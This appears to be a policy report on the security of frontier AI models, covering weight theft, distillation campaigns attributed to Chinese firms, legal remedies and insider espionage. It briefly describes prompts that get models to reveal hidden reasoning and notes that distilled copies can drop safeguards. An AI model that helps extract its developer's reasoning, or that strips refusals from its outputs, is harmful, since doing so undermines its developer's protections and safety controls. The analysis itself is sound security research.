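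According to Protothema, Anthropic said that defence against advanced state-backed attackers needed more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required government and industry to work together. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the responses Protothema reported.

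The difference between "at" and "slightly below" SL3 matters because a company at SL3 can probably stop a disgruntled employee or a criminal syndicate, while a company just short of it may not be able to. RAND's requirements for SL2 do not cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarises the assessments as putting both companies below SL3, a stronger claim than the wording in the other accounts supports. On any of these readings, both companies are at least a full level short of SL4, where protection against ordinary state operations begins.

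A single rating for a whole company also hides differences between its systems. RAND applies its levels to systems and distinguishes five settings in which developers have to protect weights: training, research, internal use, public access through the internet, and installation on a customer's own machines. A developer may guard one of these much better than another. Four days before the Financial Times report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company now trained sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He also said that Anthropic had dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Isolation protects a model during training, but once the company sells access to it, copies have to run on machines that can answer customers.

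The reported ratings are still plausible. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few of the most advanced were starting on parts of SL4. The speaker noted that this information is not public, but the guess roughly matches what the two unnamed people told the newspaper. In its answer, Anthropic also in effect admitted that its defences against states are not yet good enough.

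Stricter access controls and tighter handling of research data could slow development, Protothema notes, and companies in a race may be unwilling to accept that. Specialists who spoke to the Financial Times wanted closer co-operation with the US government, which has classified knowledge of what foreign intelligence services can do. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports similar views from more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society. The group's top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Hardware enclaves that protect weights while a model runs came fourth, and tamper-resistant modules that hold weights came eighth. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit from its advice, as they disclose, but only a government can provide the top-ranked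 item.

### The record of thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. None seems to have emerged in the following year either. The accounts of the Financial Times report describe weak defences and the damage a theft could do, but mention no actual theft.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The public learned of both leaks because copies appeared online. A foreign intelligence service could then download either model without breaking in.

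How much the lack of a confirmed theft should reassure anyone depends on how likely a theft would be to come to light. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights. If *d* is the chance that such a theft would have become public by now, and *p* is the original estimate, the estimate after hearing of no confirmed case should be:

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

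The estimate falls from 30 per cent to 4 per cent if nine thefts in ten become public, but only to 28 per cent if one in ten does.

For thieves who want money or attention, *d* is probably high, because a criminal has to offer the weights to buyers and an activist wants publicity. The silence is therefore fairly good evidence that such people have not taken the weights of a leading closed model. For states, *d* is probably low. Many of the national security specialists whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Advanced intruders often stay in a network for years before anyone finds them, and leading models have been worth stealing for only a few years. A company that discovers a theft may prefer to tell the authorities privately, and they may keep the case secret to protect their sources.

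A state may also have decided that theft was not worth the effort, because it can download models that are a few months behind, or buy access to the latest ones and train on their answers. That would explain the lack of cases even though the companies' defences, according to the reported ratings, were not built to stop a determined state. Both explanations could be true of different states, and there is not enough public evidence to tell them apart.

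Forensic watermarks could improve the record of weight thefts in future. A company that suspected a rival's product contained its weights could look for the mark and prove where they came from. But it would need to examine the suspect weights, which it could not do if a state ran them only inside its own intelligence service.

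## Copying a model through its answers

A rival who cannot steal a model's weights may still copy some of its abilities by collecting its answers. Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. It needs no break-in, and limiting outgoing data does little to stop it, because the answers are what the owner sells. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. The public record on distillation is much fuller than that on stolen weights.

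### How a student learns from a teacher

*The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) traces distillation to work by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who showed that a small model could learn to imitate a much larger one, or several at once, with little loss of accuracy. Developers now routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

A distiller starts by choosing prompts, and this choice largely determines what the student will learn. If he wants a better programmer, he sends programming problems. He stores the teacher's answers, throws out the bad ones, and trains the student on the rest in the usual way. The error that training reduces is small when the student gives the teacher's answer a high probability:

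*L* = −Σ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability the student assigns to that token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens in the answer. The sum runs over all the tokens in the answer. A token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the error. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds only 0.7.

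In the older form of distillation, the student learns more from each example. A teacher calculates a probability for every possible output before it produces one, and the student can learn to match all of these probabilities. Suppose an image model gives a photograph a 70 per cent chance of showing a wolf, 29 per cent a husky and 1 per cent a van. The student learns that wolves look more like huskies than like vans. An outside customer usually sees only the word "wolf", so they need many more examples to learn the same thing.

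A student trained on finished answers also gets little practice at recovering from its own early mistakes, because it sees only text the teacher wrote. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write an answer first, which the teachers then correct. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V4 model this way with ten teachers, according to Asia Times, and had earlier said that it used distillation for V3. Neither statement, as reported, identifies an American model as a teacher.

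### Why reasoning is worth more than final answers

Suppose the prompt is a hard mathematics problem and the answer is 42. A student model trained on the answer alone has almost nothing to imitate and may memorise it. A written solution of 3,000 tokens gives the student 3,000 predictions to learn from, including which method to try and when to check a step. Final answers are also easier to get elsewhere, since textbooks print them and a program can test whether code works.

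Training a model to reason well from scratch is expensive. Developers do it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI at massive* describes this process as technically demanding and data-intensive, and identifies reasoning records as the distillers' main target. Someone who copies a successful record does not have to pay for the failed attempts.

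Many American developers therefore hide their models' full reasoning from customers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security, warns that some prompts can still get a model to reveal it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a slightly different method, in which DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning that might lie behind an answer it had already completed. These explanations are useful training material, but they may leave out the mistakes and corrections in the original reasoning.

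Besides supplying answers, a teacher model can invent new practice problems, remove errors from existing data, and grade the student's own attempts, according to CNAS. Grading is valuable when only a strong model can judge the work, such as whether a large program still works correctly after being rewritten in another language. A grade may be a single number, so a distiller can gain a lot from very little text. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had also used Claude as a grader.

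### What the companies and the White House reported

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation. In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek's app reached the top of the iPhone charts, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American*. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work and had found new ways to disguise its activity. Maldonado writes in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* that OpenAI attributed these methods to DeepSeek employees.

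Eleven days later, Anthropic reported that it had identified about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it attributed to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges and Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for just over 150,000, or about 1 per cent. All three wanted to copy the skills that Anthropic considers Claude's best, mainly writing code, using software tools and reasoning through tasks with many steps.

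Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies confirmed some of the findings. Technical evidence like this is the right kind, but Anthropic has only described it, not published it, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust.

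The disclosure also shows that distillers run a risk that thieves of model weights do not, because their queries can show the rival which skills they lack and roughly when they hope to have them. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still active, compared its timing with MiniMax's published product plans, and watched MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

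The White House made the same accusation on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum, NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. He promised to share intelligence with companies, help them coordinate, develop defensive practices with them and "explore measures" against those responsible. He conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they could appear comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost.

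In late June, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

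On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published their own account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (advisory AA26-251A). They named six companies, which they said had together extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024.

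| Company | Its own models | American models it allegedly used | Skills it allegedly wanted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, R1 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing, answering questions, acting as an agent | Late 2024 to mid-2025 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Software engineering, mathematics | Since at least mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Claude, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, creating images and characters | Late 2025 |
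| MiniMax | M2 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning, software engineering | Late 2025 |
| StepFun | Step 4 | Claude, GPT-5 and its successors | Coding, acting as an agent | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Not specified | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning | By mid-2026 |

The agencies describe a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. Companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and spread their requests over several providers so that no single provider would see the whole campaign.

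The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the distillation that it is the "critical core" of these companies' development work. They recommend three immediate actions: detecting suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly altering the answers those accounts receive, and sharing information among model developers, cloud providers and resellers.

### Billions of tokens against trillions

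"Billions of tokens" is a small amount compared with a full training run. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's disclosure total 150 to 400 billion tokens, a figure CNAS cites. That is roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for long coding tasks but a lot for a short question. The table applies the same rate to each company.

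| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens at Lambert's rate | Share of a 15-trillion-token training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 120 to 325 billion | 0.8% to 2.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion | 0.01% to 0.03% |

None of these companies could have trained a large model on Claude's answers alone. A model gets its broad knowledge of language and the world from the first and longest stage of training, for which the developer still has to collect trillions of tokens and run thousands of chips.

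The later stages use far less data. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1, its reasoning model, on 6.4 billion tokens of example answers. Even Moonshot's share is large by comparison. But CNAS overstates the difference when it says that the extracted tokens, divided among the three companies, exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude". An equal division would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's set, and the actual division was unequal. On these figures, DeepSeek took fewer tokens from Claude than R1's set contained, although it may have taken more from other models.

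Distillation can therefore cheaply improve a model that is already good. At RAND's figure of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, even 400 billion tokens would cost under $2 million to generate. The teacher's owner supplies the chips that generate the answers, and training the student on them adds only a few per cent to the computation in a 15-trillion-token training run. Anthropic argues that export controls limit extraction at scale because it requires advanced chips. This holds for building a strong student and for generating the many trial answers that reinforcement learning needs, but much less for training on answers already generated on someone else's chips.

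A state with few chips and no strong model of its own would gain least. It could fine-tune a published model, but so could anyone else. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's skills, others can distil from that developer's model freely.

### Problems with the advisory's evidence

The advisory's dates do not fit its account of DeepSeek. The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve American models to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of those models came out after DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. One of the eight, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. Another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out at the end of September 2025, after the period the agencies give, "late 2024 to mid-2025".

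The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek went on updating both models in 2025. But they also call DeepSeek's claimed training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of distilled data, and that figure is for the first V3. Of the models on their list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one or two smaller relatives existed in time to contribute. The list also omits OpenAI's o1, although Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* says R1 appeared to rival its reasoning.

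Adding the price of the answers would hardly change the $5.6 million figure. At RAND's rate, the 3.8 billion tokens that DeepSeek may have taken from Claude would cost under $20,000 to generate, and at twenty times that rate still under $400,000. The agencies must mean by "true cost" what American companies spent on developing the skills behind the answers. A better objection to the figure is that it covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research, as DeepSeek said when it published the number.

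The Moonshot list has a different flaw, which is that it includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to use, so Moonshot could train on its answers without evading anything. The agencies also list Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro a month after MiniMax released M2 in October 2025. Later versions of M2 could again explain this. These mistakes or loose descriptions make the lists a poor guide to which American model contributed to which Chinese one, but they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

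The agencies say only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies infer this awareness and present no direct evidence that the state directed the companies. Beijing almost certainly knew of the conduct after Anthropic and the White House made the charge in public, but that does not mean the government ordered it.

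The advisory is only partly independent of the companies' claims. It repeats Anthropic's finding that MiniMax changed its target within 24 hours, and refers to industry disclosures about the proxy networks. The agencies evidently had other sources, because they describe how StepFun organised its employees' accounts, a detail that was not in Anthropic's February disclosure. They have not published the underlying records either.

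After the April memorandum, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the accusations groundless and a smear on the achievements of China's AI industry, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. The Chinese embassy in Washington told CNN that China's development resulted from "its own dedication and effort" and from international cooperation, and that China valued intellectual property rights. *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to CNN. None of the quoted replies addresses the accounts and exchanges that Anthropic counted.

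### How much distillation explains

CNAS explains why nobody can reliably measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. A researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, but outsiders have neither the data nor the starting model, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test results don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, perhaps because distillers can extract those skills more easily, or because Chinese developers chose to use their limited chips on useful skills.

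CNAS still thinks the effect is large. It argues that firms in such a competitive market would not run these campaigns if they weren't worthwhile. But the answers cost so little compared with a large training run that even a modest improvement would justify buying them. CNAS also cites more direct evidence. A researcher at Fudan University said that Chinese companies had to end their "reliance on shortcuts", a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation was widespread, and Epoch AI found that it meaningfully improved publicly available models on specific tests. China also has few firms that sell expert-written training data, so its developers may be getting such data from American models instead.

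Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, is more doubtful. He points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude of the three companies Anthropic identified, yet makes some of China's strongest models. If distillation explained most of a model's quality, DeepSeek's models should be weaker than those of the other two. This comparison is suggestive, but Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected with its own model, and OpenAI says that DeepSeek was distilling OpenAI's models too.

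The timing of Kimi K3 also suggests that copying played a limited role. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 22 July Kratsios was accusing Moonshot of using Fable to build K3. Unless Moonshot had access earlier, it had at most about six weeks to collect Fable's answers and train on them. It could have used them in the last rounds of training, but it must have done most of the work on K3 before Fable was available.

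The volumes, prices and dates suggest that distillation was a useful supplement that probably shortened the catch-up in coding and reasoning by an unknown amount. The agencies' description of distillation as the "critical core" may be right for a company such as MiniMax, which took the most, but they have not shown this for all six. A distiller also stays behind the model it copies, because it cannot start until that model is available. DeepSeek itself put V4 three to six months behind the best American models.

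### Espionage, breach of contract or competition

Both crimes in the Economic Espionage Act require a trade secret, and it's hard to find one in an answer that any paying customer could receive. A distiller never sees the weights or the code. Sokhansanj considers the strongest counterargument, that someone with thousands of coordinated accounts can learn things about a model that no ordinary customer could. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, an appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass copying of insurance quotes from a public website. But that case involved a proprietary database and allegedly copied code, and he doubts it extends to a model's answers.

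Hidden reasoning is the best candidate for a trade secret, because developers do take measures to protect it. Using false identities to obtain it could count as misrepresentation, which the law treats as an improper means. In July 2026 Sokhansanj saw no evidence that distillers had obtained complete private reasoning records. The September advisory refers to extracting reasoning, but his argument still holds if that means explanations reconstructed after the fact.

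Copyright gives the companies little protection, because American law does not treat an AI system as an author. Their clearest legal claim is breach of contract, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. Breaking those terms is usually not a crime. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), using permitted access for a forbidden purpose generally falls outside the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Sokhansanj thinks a company that returns under a false name after the provider has cut it off is at greater legal risk, because it has bypassed a barrier as well as breaking the terms.

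American companies do some of the same things. Elon Musk testified that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally did this. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged building a product on an open Chinese model, which is lawful. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, finds the government inconsistent. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department argued in court that OpenAI's training on copyrighted text was fair use, and about a week later the security agencies called Chinese training on the outputs of American models malicious. The cases differ because the Chinese companies allegedly used false accounts to get the outputs, but that is an objection only to how they got access.

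On the public evidence, distillation through false accounts is a breach of contract and probably sometimes computer fraud. Calling it economic espionage would require proof of a secret and of an intention to benefit the Chinese state. Distillation can still concern counterintelligence officers. CNAS reports that China's security services have adopted models from DeepSeek and others, so skills that a private company copied may reach the state even if the state never asked for them. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, warns that the copies may also lack the original's safeguards. A distiller decides which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals.

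Congress has considered a separate remedy, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess such campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April 2026. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging the government to pass it.

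### The cost of secretly worse answers

The agencies' most contentious recommendation is that providers alter their answers to suspected distillers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), providers can give these users less reasoning, vary the style, reach correct results by different routes, or quietly switch them to a weaker model. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but not the suspects. This would be deception in the counterintelligence sense, but by private companies against their own customers.

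Some of the customers who get worse answers will be innocent. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 22,800 distillers' accounts and nearly 100,000 honest ones, so about four in five flagged accounts will be honest. A provider can lower that share by examining only very heavy users, but the honest ones among them include businesses and researchers who depend on the answers most.

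A customer who receives a quietly weakened answer may put it into a product or a scientific paper, whereas one who knows he has been blocked can complain or go elsewhere. SecureWorld adds that by publishing the tactic, the agencies have given every heavy user reason to wonder about the quality of what he is paying for. The agencies say that distillers already run systematic checks on answer quality to detect countermeasures and can switch providers when quality drops, so they are better protected than other customers.

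Adding random noise to all outputs would avoid singling anyone out, but it would make the model less useful to everyone. Sharing information does less harm to customers but faces other obstacles. Amazon's cloud service, for example, promises customers that it won't show their prompts or the model's answers to the companies whose models it hosts, so Anthropic may never see a campaign that runs there. Sokhansanj suggests an exemption from competition law so that rival developers can compare what they do see. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that efforts against distillation should favour broader measures like these, such as shared threat intelligence and help with monitoring, because they also work against other misuse of AI models.

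## Unpublished methods and the people who know them

Distillation can copy what a model does without revealing how its developer built it. Building the next model independently requires the developer's methods, and the leading companies no longer publish most of theirs. Their engineers know many of these methods from memory, so a foreign state may do better to approach an engineer than to break into a computer.

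### What the secret methods consist of

A training recipe is the set of choices a developer makes before and during a training run, such as how many layers the model has, how large a step to take at each update, and what to do when the error suddenly jumps. A choice may be a single number, but engineers may need hundreds of trial runs to find it.

The developer also chooses a data mixture, deciding what share of the training text should be code, mathematics or ordinary web pages, how often to repeat the best material, and what to save for the end of training. A rival who learns the proportions can apply them to text he has collected himself.

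For reinforcement learning, a developer needs tasks that a program can score, and ways to stop the model from scoring well without doing the task. An engineer can explain this principle in a minute, but the tasks are software, often thousands of separate pieces, and a thief who has only heard the explanation still has to write his own.

Failed experiments are worth stealing too. Suppose 20 ideas look equally promising and only one works. A developer who tests them one by one in random order needs 10.5 tests on average to find it. A thief who learns that 10 particular ideas failed needs only 5.5, so he saves nearly half the work even though he stole no working method. Developers seldom publish their failures, and finished code contains little trace of them, so the thief probably has to learn about them from someone who was there.

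A 500-word page takes up about 3 kilobytes. A connection that needs 18.5 days to send a trillion-weight model would send that page in about two thousandths of a second. Limits on outgoing data therefore cannot protect a short description of a method.

Sometimes a capable team needs very little information about a rival's method, and can get it without theft. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it kept the details secret but said that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Other developers then knew that the approach was worth funding. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published an account of how it had trained the model.

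### The argument that experience cannot be stolen

The best-known case against the value of stolen documents comes from the study of weapons. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that modern weapons are so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. International relations scholars had generally assumed that rising states enjoy what the paper calls an "advantage of backwardness", because they can use what advanced states have already worked out.

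*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* compares two attempts to imitate a rival's military technology. Between 1890 and 1915, Imperial Germany set out to match the British navy and built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, then the most advanced in the world. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters, even though it had far better communications than Germany had and could use cyber espionage.

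Much of the difference, on this view, comes from tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and that documents do not fully convey. Writing in War on the Rocks, the Gillis quote former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Jet engines are an example. In The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis point out that even a 0.1 per cent chance of failure is too high for a fighter with one engine. To make a working engine that reliable, a manufacturer has to find and fix many small faults, and a blueprint does not show all the faults its designers learned to avoid.

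The Gillis used this argument in The Washington Post to say that officials such as Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, need not be quite so worried that cyberespionage could cause "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". China has since built several hundred J-20 stealth fighters and replaced their Russian engines with Chinese ones, so its lack of experience seems to have only delayed it.

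The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) accepts the argument for very advanced systems that draw on a wide range of industries, but objects that many of the military technologies that spread between countries are much easier to master. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, 2014 testimony published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, attributes China's better weapons to both improved manufacturing and foreign technology acquired through trade and espionage. If that is right, a state gains more from stolen designs as its own engineers improve.

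### Why AI methods travel more easily than jet engines

A program contains every instruction the computer needs, unlike an engine drawing, which leaves out much of what happens on the factory floor. A thief who has the training code and compatible chips can therefore run it as its owner did. The thief can also find out quickly whether he has understood a method, because an AI engineer can often try a training technique on a small model in an afternoon, while an engine maker may wait months to cast and test a new turbine blade.

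Large training runs still call for experience. When tens of thousands of chips work together, some break every day. Engineers must also decide whether a sudden jump in the error will correct itself or whether to go back to an earlier copy of the model. And they have to judge which results from small tests will hold in a big run. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest this is hard, because the benefit of some methods depends heavily on scale.

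Using a stolen method takes experience, and how much this protects a developer depends on who is stealing. Chinese companies have trained large models for years, so their engineers already have most of the experience they would need, and even a hint can be enough for them. A state with no such engineers could steal a document describing the method and get very little from it, so it has more reason to want the person who wrote it.

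Hiring that person also gets round the tacit-knowledge problem, because he brings his experience with him. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a November 2025 study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes an old industrial example. China wanted DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. In the early 1990s DuPont asked $75 million for a licence, and China declined. Pangang, a state-owned group, later signed contracts worth $24 million with a US consulting firm run by Walter Liew, who had assembled a team of former DuPont employees and passed on DuPont's secrets.

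Pangang agreed to work with the firm of a second consultant, Tze Chao, if he could supply both former DuPont employees and blueprints of DuPont's plants. It apparently understood, as the Gillis did, that blueprints were not enough. Hao Zhang, an engineer who took radio-filter technology from an American chip company, had a similar idea. Before he left for a Chinese university in 2009, he suggested to an official there that he stay in the United States long enough to "master the technology".

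### How a foreign state reaches the people

Darren Tromblay, who wrote the ITIF study, was a US intelligence analyst for more than two decades. He describes roughly 20 cases, largely from court documents and press reports, but gives no overall count and does not explain how he selected them. The study is therefore useful for learning which techniques spies have used, but a poor guide to how often they use them. Most of the cases concern physical products such as aircraft engines, chemicals and seeds, where experience matters more than it does in software.

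#### Open hiring and front companies

The simplest way to get an expert is to offer her a better job. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2011 and later chose a former head of Stanford University's AI laboratory to lead its research there. Most people who change jobs take only their skills. ITIF calls it "a short step" from such a job to handing over a former employer's secrets, but gives no example from that office.

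A front company hides the real employer, so an engineer who works for one may believe that he is advising an ordinary American business. Shan Shi ran a Houston company whose only shareholder was a Chinese firm. That firm planned to sell syntactic foam, a material used in deep-sea equipment, to China's military. Shi hired a competitor's former engineer through another company he owned, and the engineer supplied four trade secrets before Shi moved him openly to the Houston firm. In another case, Szuhsiung Ho recruited current and retired American nuclear engineers for a Chinese state company that, he said, wanted to "bypass the research stage".

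#### Consulting work that escalates

Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's Counterintelligence and Espionage Division, says foreign intelligence officers now do much of their recruiting online, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe. An officer or proxy poses as a consulting company, often using a false identity created with AI, and first pays for something harmless, such as a research paper. Later requests move towards company secrets or classified material. Odd phrasing used to give some of these approaches away, but AI-written messages are fluent.

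The case of Yanjun Xu, which predates these tools, shows how the escalation works. Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, wanted GE Aviation's engine technology. A Chinese university official invited one of the company's engineers over LinkedIn to give a talk, with detailed suggestions about what to cover. Xu met the engineer there, under the cover of a provincial science association. He kept up the correspondence, proposed a meeting in Europe, and asked the engineer to copy a directory of GE's files onto a hard drive beforehand. Police arrested Xu when he arrived in Belgium for the meeting. The first step was an academic invitation like those AI researchers receive all the time, most of which are genuine.

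#### Talent programmes

A talent programme is a government-backed scheme that recruits experts from abroad with money, posts or start-up funding. China launched its best-known one, the Thousand Talents Program, in 2008. Joining one is not theft, but applicants compete for its rewards, and a trade secret can strengthen an application. Yu Long, who worked at a US aerospace research centre, had to provide documents to support the claims in his application. He later pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets. Xiaorong You, a chemist at Coca-Cola, took formulas for food-can coatings that competing companies had spent about $120 million developing. Her partner in China promised to help her win an award from the Thousand Talents Program.

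ITIF cites a New York Times report that 600 of the programme's recruits worked for American companies. Prosecutors have convicted only a few of them. The rest may have taken nothing, or there may have been too little proof that they did, so membership alone is weak evidence of spying. After American investigators began looking into the programme, China took the membership list offline and started a successor, which seeks people in senior positions at internationally known companies. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, also applied to a Chinese talent programme.

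#### Relatives and planted insiders

A government can also force a loyal expert to pass on secrets by threatening his family in his home country. Emigrants from any country with a powerful security service are exposed to this pressure. None of the cases in the ITIF study centers on such a threat, but this is weak evidence that they are rare, because a victim who reports one to the FBI may put his relatives in greater danger.

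Some foreign actors get hired themselves instead of recruiting employees. Rozhavsky described people who take remote jobs at American companies under stolen identities, while accomplices in the United States keep the company laptops running at a local address. US prosecutors have tied many such schemes to North Korea, which mainly wants the salaries. The same access would let a spy read a developer's code and internal messages.

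Because AI methods lose value within months, an insider who stays in his job should be worth more than one who leaves with a drive full of files. Dongfan Chung, an aerospace engineer, offered to help China in 1979 and stayed at Rockwell and then Boeing until 2002. FBI agents later found more than 250,000 pages of documents in and under his house. Half of an aircraft manual may still be useful after 20 years, whereas a note on AI training methods is probably no longer useful after 20 months.

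### The recorder at OpenAI

A recorder hidden at OpenAI targeted conversations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper, in a conference room where executives often discussed unpublished research, products and dealings with governments. The arrested engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, is a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025.

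Prosecutors say they found more than 160 hours of recordings on his laptop, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI believes he installed the device only two days before its staff found it. If both are correct, he must have made most of the recordings earlier.

The specific items prosecutors have described are a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, and a photograph of the terms of a business deal. They also say he repeatedly asked an OpenAI tool about the company's meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and a Saudi ministry. This information would be more useful to a government negotiating with OpenAI than to one training a model. But anyone who recorded that room for long enough would probably have heard about research too.

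No one has proved that a state was behind it. Hindustan Times' *FBI Explores Espionage Case Against Saudi OpenAI Suspect* reports that prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that Alfozan wanted to wait until his OpenAI shares had vested. A law-enforcement official said the FBI was considering an economic espionage charge even if nobody had recruited him. Such a charge is possible because section 1831 requires an intention to benefit a foreign government but doesn't require an order from one.

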